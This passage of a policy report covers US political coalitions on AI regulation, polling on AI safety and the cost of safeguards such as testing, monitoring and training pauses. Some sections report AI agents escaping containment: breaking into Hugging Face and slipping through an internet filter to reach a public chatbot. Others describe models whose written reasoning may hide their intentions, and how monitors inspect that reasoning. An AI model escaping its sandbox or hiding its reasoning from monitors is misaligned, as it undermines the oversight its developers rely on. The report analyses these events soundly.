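Other conservatives disagree, and they have more influence in the White House. In Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Toscano blames the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on his adviser David Sacks, whom he calls a representative of Big Tech. Sacks warned of the economic consequences of a reversal in AI investment. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) writes that the wider "tech right" believes AI will bring abundance, and that regulation helps China and protects leading companies. The last point deserves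 a serious answer, because large companies can afford compliance departments more easily than start-ups can. This argument also appeals to the same dislike of Big Tech that Hawley draws on.

Each side says it speaks for Republican voters. A group called Humans First says it represents Trump's base, but *AI scrambles the political map* (Axios, 2026) quotes people familiar with the administration as saying that nobody in the group has any influence there.

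### Workers and corporate power

Progressives worry more about who owns AI and who is harmed by it. The Pro-Human AI Declaration's supporters include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Its 33 principles include broad sharing of the gains from AI, no monopolies, no bailouts for AI companies, and democratic support for decisions about how AI changes work. Mills and Curi report that House Democrats have since drafted a resolution against bailouts.

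Gage uses the name "AI populists" for people who think the problem is who controls the technology, not the technology itself. On this view, a model can pass every safety test and still do harm if it gives a few companies power over everyone else, so testing and delay would do little to satisfy them.

Concern for civil liberties brings some progressives closer to the libertarian right. Axios reports that Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is looking for allies there on AI surveillance. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, criticise Trump's December 2025 order against state AI rules for siding with industry lobbyists over consumers and advocates. They also complain that few leaders in either party have taken a strong stand.

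Some on the centre-left think attacking technology companies loses elections. Saunders's *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It* discusses a report by Dave Vorland of the Chamber of Progress, a centre-left group with ties to the technology industry. Vorland argues that four years of hostility to technology companies cost Democrats working-class voters and young men. He points to November 2025 polling in which seven of the largest companies had an average net favourability of +34, while "Big Tech" as a category scored −2.

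Those numbers are a good reason to be careful with slogans, but people can like a company's products and still want the government to test its models. The November 2026 midterms didn't help his case either. By Gage's count, AI populist groups campaigned against 11 candidates, and all of them lost. Most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many would probably have lost anyway.

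### Security arguments for and against

Security specialists who favour caution see an uncontrollable AI system as a threat to the country that builds it. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Jon Wolfsthal, who has served as a senior director at the National Security Council, both signed the superintelligence statement. Wolfsthal argues that developers must not release a system that is smarter and faster than humanity and just as lethal until they know it cannot escape human control. By this argument, building such a system first doesn't protect a country that can't control it.

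The case against caution rests on national security too. When Hawley introduced his bill, the White House was warning that regulation could hurt the United States in its competition with China (Axios, *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, 2025). Many voters take both arguments seriously. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but people were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind.

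But few people seem confident that AI will help the US compete with China. In Annenberg's spring survey, 5% expected it to have a positive effect on US competition with China, 43% expected a negative one, and 30% weren't sure. The question was vague, so some who answered "negative" may have been thinking of a more dangerous rivalry.

### What the shared texts leave open

People who disagree about AI have signed the same documents partly because the documents leave the hardest decisions for later. Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed the superintelligence statement. It doesn't specify who would judge whether its two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, have been met. Signers also disagree about what it asks for. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in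 the usual sense", while Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, says experts want to ban superintelligence. The Pro-Human AI Declaration required even less agreement, since its signers agreed only with the "spirit" of its principles.

Hawley wrote his bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require anyone developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. A company that deployed a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

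Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines an "adverse AI incident" to cover loss of control, use by terrorists or foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or labour markets. This gives almost everyone in the coalition a reason to support the bill. But it sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer that cooperated could release a model however badly it did in the tests. The senators agreed to collect evidence but put off deciding what the government should do with it. The energy secretary would have almost a year to recommend permanent rules to Congress, and the programme would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation.

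Voters disagree in similar ways about which harms matter. The table gives the percentage of each group in Annenberg's June and July 2026 survey that expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years.

| Area | All | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. | Gap between Dem. and Rep. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data security | 69 | 74 | 68 | 65 | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 61 | 66 | 56 | 57 | 9 |
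| Accuracy of news and information | 51 | 57 | 52 | 45 | 12 |
| Education and skills | 40 | 46 | 41 | 33 | 13 |
| Jobs | 58 | 66 | 57 | 50 | 16 |
| Environment | 48 | 58 | 50 | 37 | 21 |

Voters in the two parties agree most on privacy and children, where the harm comes mostly from products already in use. Testing whether a new frontier model can design a bioweapon would not reduce that harm. Nor would it address the concerns of people who oppose data centres. By Gage's count, they won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, with left-wing and right-wing populists on the same side. A politician can truthfully say that most voters want AI safety while offering them a law that doesn't address the harm they have in mind.

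Voters are also unsure who should make the rules. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% wanted the states to, but a third had no opinion. Most people distrust both the government and AI companies. Still, in the December 2025 Fox News poll, women and younger voters favoured letting the technology industry monitor itself, while men and voters over 65 favoured Congress.

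## How firm the preference for safety is

The size of the majority for AI safety depends on how the question is worded, but most people usually still favor safety, even after hearing the case against regulation. Thinking about China reduces support more. Nobody seems to have asked people whether they would still favor safety if it meant a specific loss, such as a year's delay or a later cure, and very few people choose a candidate because of AI safety.

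### What the wording does

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. Five were forced choices, and three asked people to support or oppose a single proposal. Support was lowest (59%) for having the government test top models on national-security grounds, and highest (78%) when voters chose between mandatory standards and no regulation at all. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least five to two on every question. The 19-point range reflects differences between the policies as well as the wording. Support averaged 68% in the forced choices and 65% in the other three questions, so the format made little difference.

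The alternative people are offered matters more. Support for a ban on local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safeguards, although the wording of the ban stayed the same. Support for a pause may depend just as much on the alternative, at least among the president's keenest supporters. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause.

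When the only alternative is no regulation, support for a ban seems to be growing. In the institute's January 2025 poll, described in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 48% preferred a ban on more powerful AI and 18% preferred no regulation. By June 2026, 63% preferred a ban and 17% preferred no regulation, while the undecided share had fallen from about 34% to 20%.

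The institute found the highest support when it asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. In those questions, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that Congress should ensure that the risk of losing control of AI is dealt with. Neither statement mentioned a drawback, and both figures may have been inflated by agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them.

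One remedy is to ask about both support and opposition. In the survey behind *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people rated on a seven-point scale how much they supported regulation that slows AI down, and then how much they opposed it. The researchers reversed the second rating and averaged the two with a third item, on support for public campaigns to slow AI. Someone who strongly agreed with all three statements would score 5 instead of 7. That is still above the midpoint of 4, so the method reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Forced-choice questions like Gallup's avoid the problem because they contain no statement to agree with.

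The word "safety" attracts support in these polls because hardly anyone is against it. Gallup asked about rules for "AI safety and data security", and Change Research asked about rules to make AI "safe and fair". A good test would ask half the sample about "safety rules" and the other half about "government restrictions". The nearest published experiment, in a June 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, instead varied whether a question about careful management referred to AI, robots or both. *Appendix C* of their 2019 report on American attitudes shows that this made no difference.

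Polls still find majorities for more regulation when their questions don't mention safety. For example, 65% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. The word "safety" probably raises Gallup's 80% somewhat, but it doesn't account for the majority.

Sponsors can also bias a poll by choosing the questions, their order and which results to publish. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that counted jobs created by data centres, accused the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research of doing all three. One question in Blue Rose's March 2026 survey contrasted help for American workers with incentives that let technology companies profit "while eliminating jobs". In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF also objects that the report led with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful and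 buried a near-even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%).

The complaint about the workers question is fair, because few people would choose the second option as worded. But the same survey found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, a lower share than Pew and AP-NORC found, so the slant didn't inflate every answer.

The best answer to suspicion about poll sponsors is a similar result from a pollster with no stake in the issue. Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 adults on 24–27 September 2026 about independent safety standards for AI. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 86% supported them even if they slowed development. That is higher than the support the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, found for any of its own oversight proposals.

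### What happens when people think about China

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same people the same question twice. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After people considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell to 50% and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%, which reduced the lead for limits from 47 points to 17.

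A poll that asks the same question before and after an argument can exaggerate the argument's effect. People who get the question twice can guess what the pollster expects, and these respondents had considered only one side's argument in between. The poll may also understate the effect, because a survey lasts a few minutes and a campaign can repeat the same argument for months.

Other polls mention the rivalry in their questions. The table compares two of them with the America's New Majority Project survey. The table's last column counts only people who picked a side, because pollsters treat undecided respondents differently.

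| Poll | What people heard about rivals | Caution (%) | Speed (%) | Caution, among those who picked a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America's New Majority Project, first answer | Nothing yet | 66 | 19 | 78 |
| America's New Majority Project, second answer | China could become the world leader in AI | 50 | 33 | 60 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Speed would help the US outpace China | 50 | 23 | 68 |
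| Fox News, December 2025 | Speed would keep the US ahead of countries like China | 80 | 20 | 80 |

In each poll, more respondents chose the cautious option, but the margins varied widely. Fox News offered "a careful approach", which is a smaller commitment than limits on development. The AI Policy Institute's cautious option was much more ambitious. According to TIME, it called for the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and tests.

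In another question from the same 2024 poll, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose a careful approach over being the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the institute had described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. A voter worried about China could therefore have chosen either option as a way to protect the country.

More recent evidence is mixed. In April 2026, Swartz found that a majority supported stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Respondents to the Politico poll were split on slowing down at the risk of falling behind. Voters may be more willing to accept rules that could mean losing the lead than something called a slowdown. A better test would be to ask everyone the same question but mention China to only a random half. Mentioning China can affect answers on other subjects. FlowingData's *Survey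 answers and framing the question* describes an analysis of tariff polls in which less than half of respondents were in favour when the question was generic, and support was higher when it mentioned China.

The warning about China is also less persuasive to younger voters. The Pew Research Center found that 56% of people aged 65 and over thought it was extremely or very important for the US to lead in AI, compared with 26% of those under 30. In the America's New Majority Project survey, 43% of all respondents but 23% of Generation Z thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater danger to American safety than rapid AI development at home.

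In Pew's survey, 36% of Americans said China was more advanced in AI than the US, and 12% said the US was ahead. Some of those who put China ahead may want the US to catch up, while others may think it has little lead left to protect.

People also rate competing with China as less important than keeping control of AI when asked about each separately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the September AP-NORC poll called human control of AI extremely or very important for the government to ensure. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. A March 2026 poll described in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) also found control rated above competition with China, though a coalition of artists whose work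 AI threatens commissioned it. Respondents could rate every goal as important, so these results are weaker evidence than a forced choice.

### After hearing both sides

Most polls survey people who have never heard a good argument against AI regulation. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation shows people a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side before asking them to decide, and experts from both sides review the text. Its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a consultation with 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025.

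Between 59% and 69% of people were convinced by the arguments against regulation, including the arguments that excessive caution would hurt innovation and that companies can address risks faster than the government can. The arguments for regulation convinced 77% to 84%, so at least a third of people must have found arguments on both sides convincing. In the end, 79% wanted AI programs to pass a government test before anyone could use them, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. Support for this had been 81% in March 2024. Government audits of programs already in use had 78% support.

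Those tests would look for illegal behaviour, bias and security flaws in AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Support for them doesn't necessarily mean support for testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. The briefing may also have increased support for regulation. In its questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told people that some AI programs had broken regulations without being instructed to, given wrong information and treated some groups unfairly. These examples are accurate, but a list of failures is likely to make tests look sensible.

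The program also tested an argument about rivals when it asked people about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and fire on targets without human control. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the claim that restraint by the US and its allies could give their enemies an advantage. Even so, 74% favoured the treaty, with almost no difference between the parties. That was down from 81% in 2024, the largest fall on any proposal whose 2024 figure the program reported. Because a treaty would also bind the rivals who signed it, it is easier to accept than slowing down alone.

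### How much AI matters to voters

Support for AI safety is broad, but few people base their vote on it. In May 2026, 1% of likely voters in competitive congressional districts named AI as the top priority for Congress (Navigator Research, 2026, *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey*). After the November midterms, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that 1% of voters said AI had driven their vote, the lowest of any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

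More people choose AI when they can name several issues, but nearly all of them care more about something else. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, while 85% counted the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. Gallup's October poll found a similar order at the top, with the economy, health care and the Iran war first (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

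Voters act on AI when they can vote on it directly, at least in the case of data centres. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local contests in November. In those 40, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement that would have affected data centres. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions.

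The effect on candidates is harder to judge. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. In Ohio's Senate race, opponents of local data centres voted for the winner, the Democrat Sherrod Brown, according to the CBS News exit poll (2026). But Democrats did well generally that year, and they oppose data centres more than Republicans do, so many of these voters would have backed the same candidates anyway. Electricity bills and water use, which are unrelated to the safety of frontier models, also drive much of the opposition.

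Opinions that people seldom think about are usually easier to change, and no party is yet identified with this one. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staff put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms. AI may come to matter more to voters, since 74% of those in the AI Policy Institute's June survey expected it to become a more important political issue.

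### A price nobody has named

In most of these questions, pollsters say only that AI would develop "more slowly". Quinnipiac didn't say how much its independent standards would slow development, and neither did Gallup. Lundgren and Tallberg set people's safety against technological innovation in their seven-country experiment, but didn't say how much of either was at stake. Losing the lead to China is the most specific downside of caution that pollsters have mentioned, and mentioning it seems to reduce support. No published survey appears to give figures for lost growth, higher bills, later medicines or months of delay.

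A pollster could easily design a survey to measure how long a delay people would accept. It would describe the same safeguards to everyone, then tell randomly chosen groups that these would delay new models by one month, six months or three years. If support fell from 80% with a six-month delay to 45% with a three-year delay, the longest delay a majority would accept would be between six months and three years. The same method would work with a cost in dollars per household. Either version would probably still overstate what people would accept, because respondents wouldn't have to bear the delay or expense they agreed to.

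Delayed cures might be the hardest consequence of slowing down to accept, since medical research is the only area where most people in Annenberg's survey expected AI to do good. People may hardly notice other losses. When Buchanan told focus groups that data centres help power services such as GPS navigation and Netflix, some participants replied that those already worked fine and asked why more data centres should be built. People who see nothing to lose will easily agree to a slower pace, but they may change their minds if they notice a loss.

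A legislator can fairly cite the polls in support of mandatory testing and standards, even if they slow development, but not in support of a delay of any particular length. People who told Gallup that safety rules should stay even if AI develops more slowly may have pictured delays of anywhere from a few weeks to ten years.

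## How safeguards slow development, and by how much

A safeguard slows AI development only when the next step has to wait for it. A project's critical path is the chain of steps that determines how soon the project can finish, so a delay in any of those steps delays the whole project.

Suppose a company starts a new model every 17 weeks, about the time it takes for the length of tasks that frontier models can handle to double. It then adds six weeks of testing to each model. How much this slows the company depends on what has to wait for the testing to finish.

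| What waits for the tests | Weeks between models | Models a year | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the release | 17 | 3.1 | None |
| The release, and the next training run for two of the six weeks | 19 | 2.7 | −11% |
| The release, and the next training run for all six weeks | 23 | 2.3 | −26% |

If only the release waits for the safety tests, each model reaches users six weeks late, but the delay never grows. If training the next model also waits, the delays add up. After two years, the company would have completed about 4.5 development cycles instead of 6.1. If each model handles tasks twice as long as the one before, the company's best model would handle tasks a third as long as it would have without the tests.

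A 26% slowdown is probably close to the worst case for six weeks of testing. Chips that would otherwise sit idle can run other experiments, and researchers can use the extra weeks to improve the next model. But assuming no slowdown can be too optimistic, because AI companies use their own models to build new ones. If staff can't use a new model until it passes its tests, research slows even if training isn't paused. If each new model lets staff work 50% faster than the last one did, getting it six weeks late stretches the cycle from 17 weeks to 19, because they spend those six weeks working at the old speed. With a 10% gain in speed, the cycle stretches by only about half a week.

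OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different safeguards for research, internal deployment (use by staff) and external deployment. The company requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

### Testing before release

Before a company launches a model, its staff and outside specialists try to make the model do harm (known as red-teaming) and measure how good it is at dangerous tasks such as hacking. This testing delays the launch, but usually not the next training run.

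Outside testers have had from a few days to several months to test a model. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes more than 100 outside testers who worked on GPT-4o for several months before its launch in 2024. OpenAI gave testers about six weeks with the first models in its o1 series, from early August to mid-September 2024. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that some testers were by then getting less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

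These periods aren't directly comparable, because the GPT-4o and o1 testers worked with a series of unfinished versions. Testing early versions keeps most of the work from delaying release, because it happens while training continues. But the finished model may behave differently from the versions tested, so testers still have to run some checks at the end.

A company can also release a finished model in stages. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The programmer Willison reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that Anthropic did this because the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. About 150 organisations received it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). On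 9 June, nine weeks after the preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

Most customers therefore waited nine weeks for abilities that a few defenders already had. Development continued during that time, and the partners received an upgraded model, Mythos 5, on the same day the public received Fable 5. Anthropic might have developed models faster without the restriction, for example by earning more from an earlier launch, but the restriction seems to have delayed release much more than it slowed development.

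### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but have ongoing access much like an employee's. In the plan Amodei published in September 2026, they would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Embedded evaluators examine a model while the company builds it, so nobody normally has to wait for them. They could even shorten the final tests, since they would already know the model well. Staff would have to spend time answering their questions, and there would be some added security risk because more people could see the company's secrets. Amodei's plan gives the evaluators no veto over training, so they would delay development only if they found a problem that the company or a government considered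 serious enough to stop for.

Outsiders do find such problems. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Fixing a vulnerability takes engineers away from other work, but recovering after a model has exploited one can take much longer. Comparing development with and without evaluators therefore overstates the delay they cause if it leaves out the incidents they prevent.

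### Government approval

An approval system adds a decision by someone outside the company. In his June essay on AI policy, Amodei proposed that a qualified third party test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

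The power he describes applies to deployment, so customers would wait but training could continue. Hassabis's 30-day review would also delay deployment and not training. Each model would come out about four weeks later, but new models would appear as often as before.

A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, according to Amodei. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 68% of voters wanted a formal review of AI like the one for drugs, but few can have wanted it to take that long. Most of the time in drug review goes on trials in people, which have no equivalent in testing a model for hacking skill. But testing an AI system's long-term effects on its users would also take months or years.

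Even a short review can cause a long delay if the reviewers can't keep up. Suppose five companies each submit a model every 17 weeks and a single government team needs six weeks to review each one. The team would finish fewer than three models every 17 weeks while five arrived. After a year, about six or seven models would be waiting, and a newly submitted one would wait about 40 weeks for its review to start. A second team would remove the backlog. Amodei suggests that the government could authorise private organisations to do the testing, which would make it easier to add capacity, though the government would then have to make sure the testers didn't compete by being lenient.

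Companies can plan around a known deadline more easily than a sudden order like the one that delayed GPT-5.6. A formal system with fixed deadlines could therefore be less disruptive than the improvised one it would replace. Amodei also wants rules against political favouritism, because an official who can delay a launch can use that power to punish a company for other reasons.

### Security and containment

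Security measures protect a model from theft and keep it from accessing systems it shouldn't. They affect the pace of development more than release tests do, because the most dangerous models need them during training.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, distinguishes two levels of dangerous ability. At the "High" level, OpenAI holds back deployment until it has reduced the risk sufficiently. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Once a model reaches Critical, safeguards can therefore delay its development as well as its release.

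OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this level as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company had already begun to tighten its research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains what it changed.

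OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. It isolated model-written programs more strictly, cut risky workloads off from the internet and used its own models to attack the defences continuously. On 18 August, engineers still had many Astra workloads to move to the new environments and were giving priority to safety research. OpenAI said that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total in dollars or weeks.

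OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, though the share varies a good deal from task to task. Detectors now inspect the models' internal activity as the models produce each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems that examine the model's reasoning and actions.

If a company had a fixed supply of chips and monitoring added 20% to the computing its work required, monitoring everything would cut useful work by about 17%, since 1 divided by 1.2 is 0.83. Monitoring only half the work would cut it by about 9%. Progress would probably slow by less, because it also depends on ideas and data. A company that can buy more chips can avoid the slowdown. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the extra computing.

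Alarms can also interrupt training. The monitoring system should raise one within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they must pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A system that raises many false alarms would become expensive, but one that raises few might miss real attacks. Some of the monitoring relies on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but research by Anthropic and others has found that this doesn't always reflect what the model is doing. OpenAI says it has designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

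In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Developers could write the safety case while making other preparations, but training would have to wait for any part that was late.

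### Removing or blocking dangerous abilities

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, or train the model on everything and block dangerous requests afterwards. The main drawback of either approach is usually lost capability rather than delay, because the work can happen before training starts or while other tests are under way.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run its trained parameters). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

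The safeguard had modest drawbacks but gave only modest protection. A model that scores 81% on a hacking test is still good at hacking, probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Removal may work better when the danger comes from specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data, which took less than 1% of the computation used for training. They saw no loss in unrelated abilities, though their models were far smaller than frontier ones.

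Blocking suits companies that run their models on their own servers. When someone asks Fable 5 about certain dangerous topics, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and admits that some of these requests are harmless. It set the filters cautiously so that it could release the model quickly. A more accurate filter would have taken longer to build, so Anthropic in effect accepted more false alarms to launch earlier.

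An average of 5% also doesn't show how unevenly the filter affects users. Someone who uses Fable 5 to write letters may never notice it, while a security researcher may run into it every day. For this reason, Anthropic offers a small group of defenders Mythos 5, the same model with some of the filters removed. A developer of an open-weight model can't enforce either arrangement, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

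### Pauses

A pause delays development by design, but the length of the delay depends on which work stops and for how long. OpenAI stopped some of its frontier work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026.

The first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy, while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Smaller training runs continued. The largest planned run was still on hold when the company described the pause on 18 August, and OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller runs before starting it. The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

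The second pause followed a narrower failure on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the internet address filter and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. The company stopped the run, then decided to halt all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to look for other gaps. Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, with no internet access for frontier training, according to KSL.

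The two pauses lasted 25 days at most. Even if all of OpenAI's progress had stopped for that long, a company whose models' task length doubles every four months would have fallen about 15% behind where it would otherwise have been. The loss was probably smaller, because much of the company's work continued. The hold on the largest run and the slow return of Astra workloads may have slowed development more than either pause. But they didn't keep Astra from the public for long, since an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was among the strongest public models by early December.

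Both pauses were short partly because OpenAI knew which weaknesses it had to repair. Researchers don't know in the same way what they would have to fix to solve alignment, so nobody can say in advance how long a pause would last if it continued until alignment was solved. The length of OpenAI's pauses is therefore not a reliable estimate for that kind of pause.

### What the laws cost

The best-known estimates for the EU AI Act concern ordinary "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In its 2021 proposal for the law, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. The total is about 5% to 9% of the system's price.

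Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, estimated the total cost at €31 billion over five years. He wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of ITIF, which is generally sceptical of technology regulation. His estimate relied on a figure of 17% in extra costs from a study the Commission had ordered. Laurer, Renda and Yeung (2021), who had worked on that study, replied in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only at companies with none of the required practices in place. The €31 billion is therefore far too high. Both estimates predate the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so neither measures what a frontier developer pays.

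California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. Neither law makes a company wait for the government's permission to train or release a model, so the cost is mostly in staff. If a company employed 20 people on this at $500,000 each, a generous assumption for laws that mostly require documents, it would spend $10 million a year.

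*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Even a generously staffed compliance team costs little compared with a run of that size.

| Item, for a $1 billion training run lasting 17 weeks | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A year of compliance staff | 20 people at $500,000 each | $10 million |
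| Monitoring | 20% overhead on half the computing | $100 million |
| A two-week stop | All the computing sits idle | $118 million |

These are illustrations, and a real company would find other work for idle chips. But the gap is large enough that the assumptions could be quite wrong without changing the order. Time and computing power cost far more than paperwork, so a law that requires only documents slows frontier development very little, while one that delays training could slow it a good deal.

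Complying takes even less work for companies that already have safety policies, because they can reuse them instead of starting from scratch. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and builds on its existing Preparedness Framework.

Some scholars go further and argue that good rules speed up innovation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that clear rules reduce the uncertainty that can keep companies from investing, and says that companies report smoother development under well-designed governance. Much of the research behind this view concerns environmental rules, and one review he cites found that they generally had small effects on competitiveness. But carmakers had years to redesign engines for new emission standards, while a frontier developer can fall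 noticeably behind in two months. So Abiri's argument is more convincing for liability and reporting rules than for a test that delays the next training run.

Some compliance costs don't depend on a company's size, so they can fall harder on small firms. The Commission's study estimated that setting up a quality management system, the internal procedures that the Act requires for high-risk products, would cost €193,000 to €330,000. That is 2% to 3% of annual revenue for a company that takes in €10 million, but a negligible share of Google's. A start-up may also have no lawyers or security staff.

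eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* makes a similar argument about OpenAI's monitoring, which it says raises the barrier to entry for companies that want to build frontier models. This is only partly right. An overhead of 20% grows with the amount of computing, so a company that uses a tenth as much pays a tenth as much. Designing the monitoring system is the part that costs a newcomer proportionally more, unless it can buy one from somebody else.

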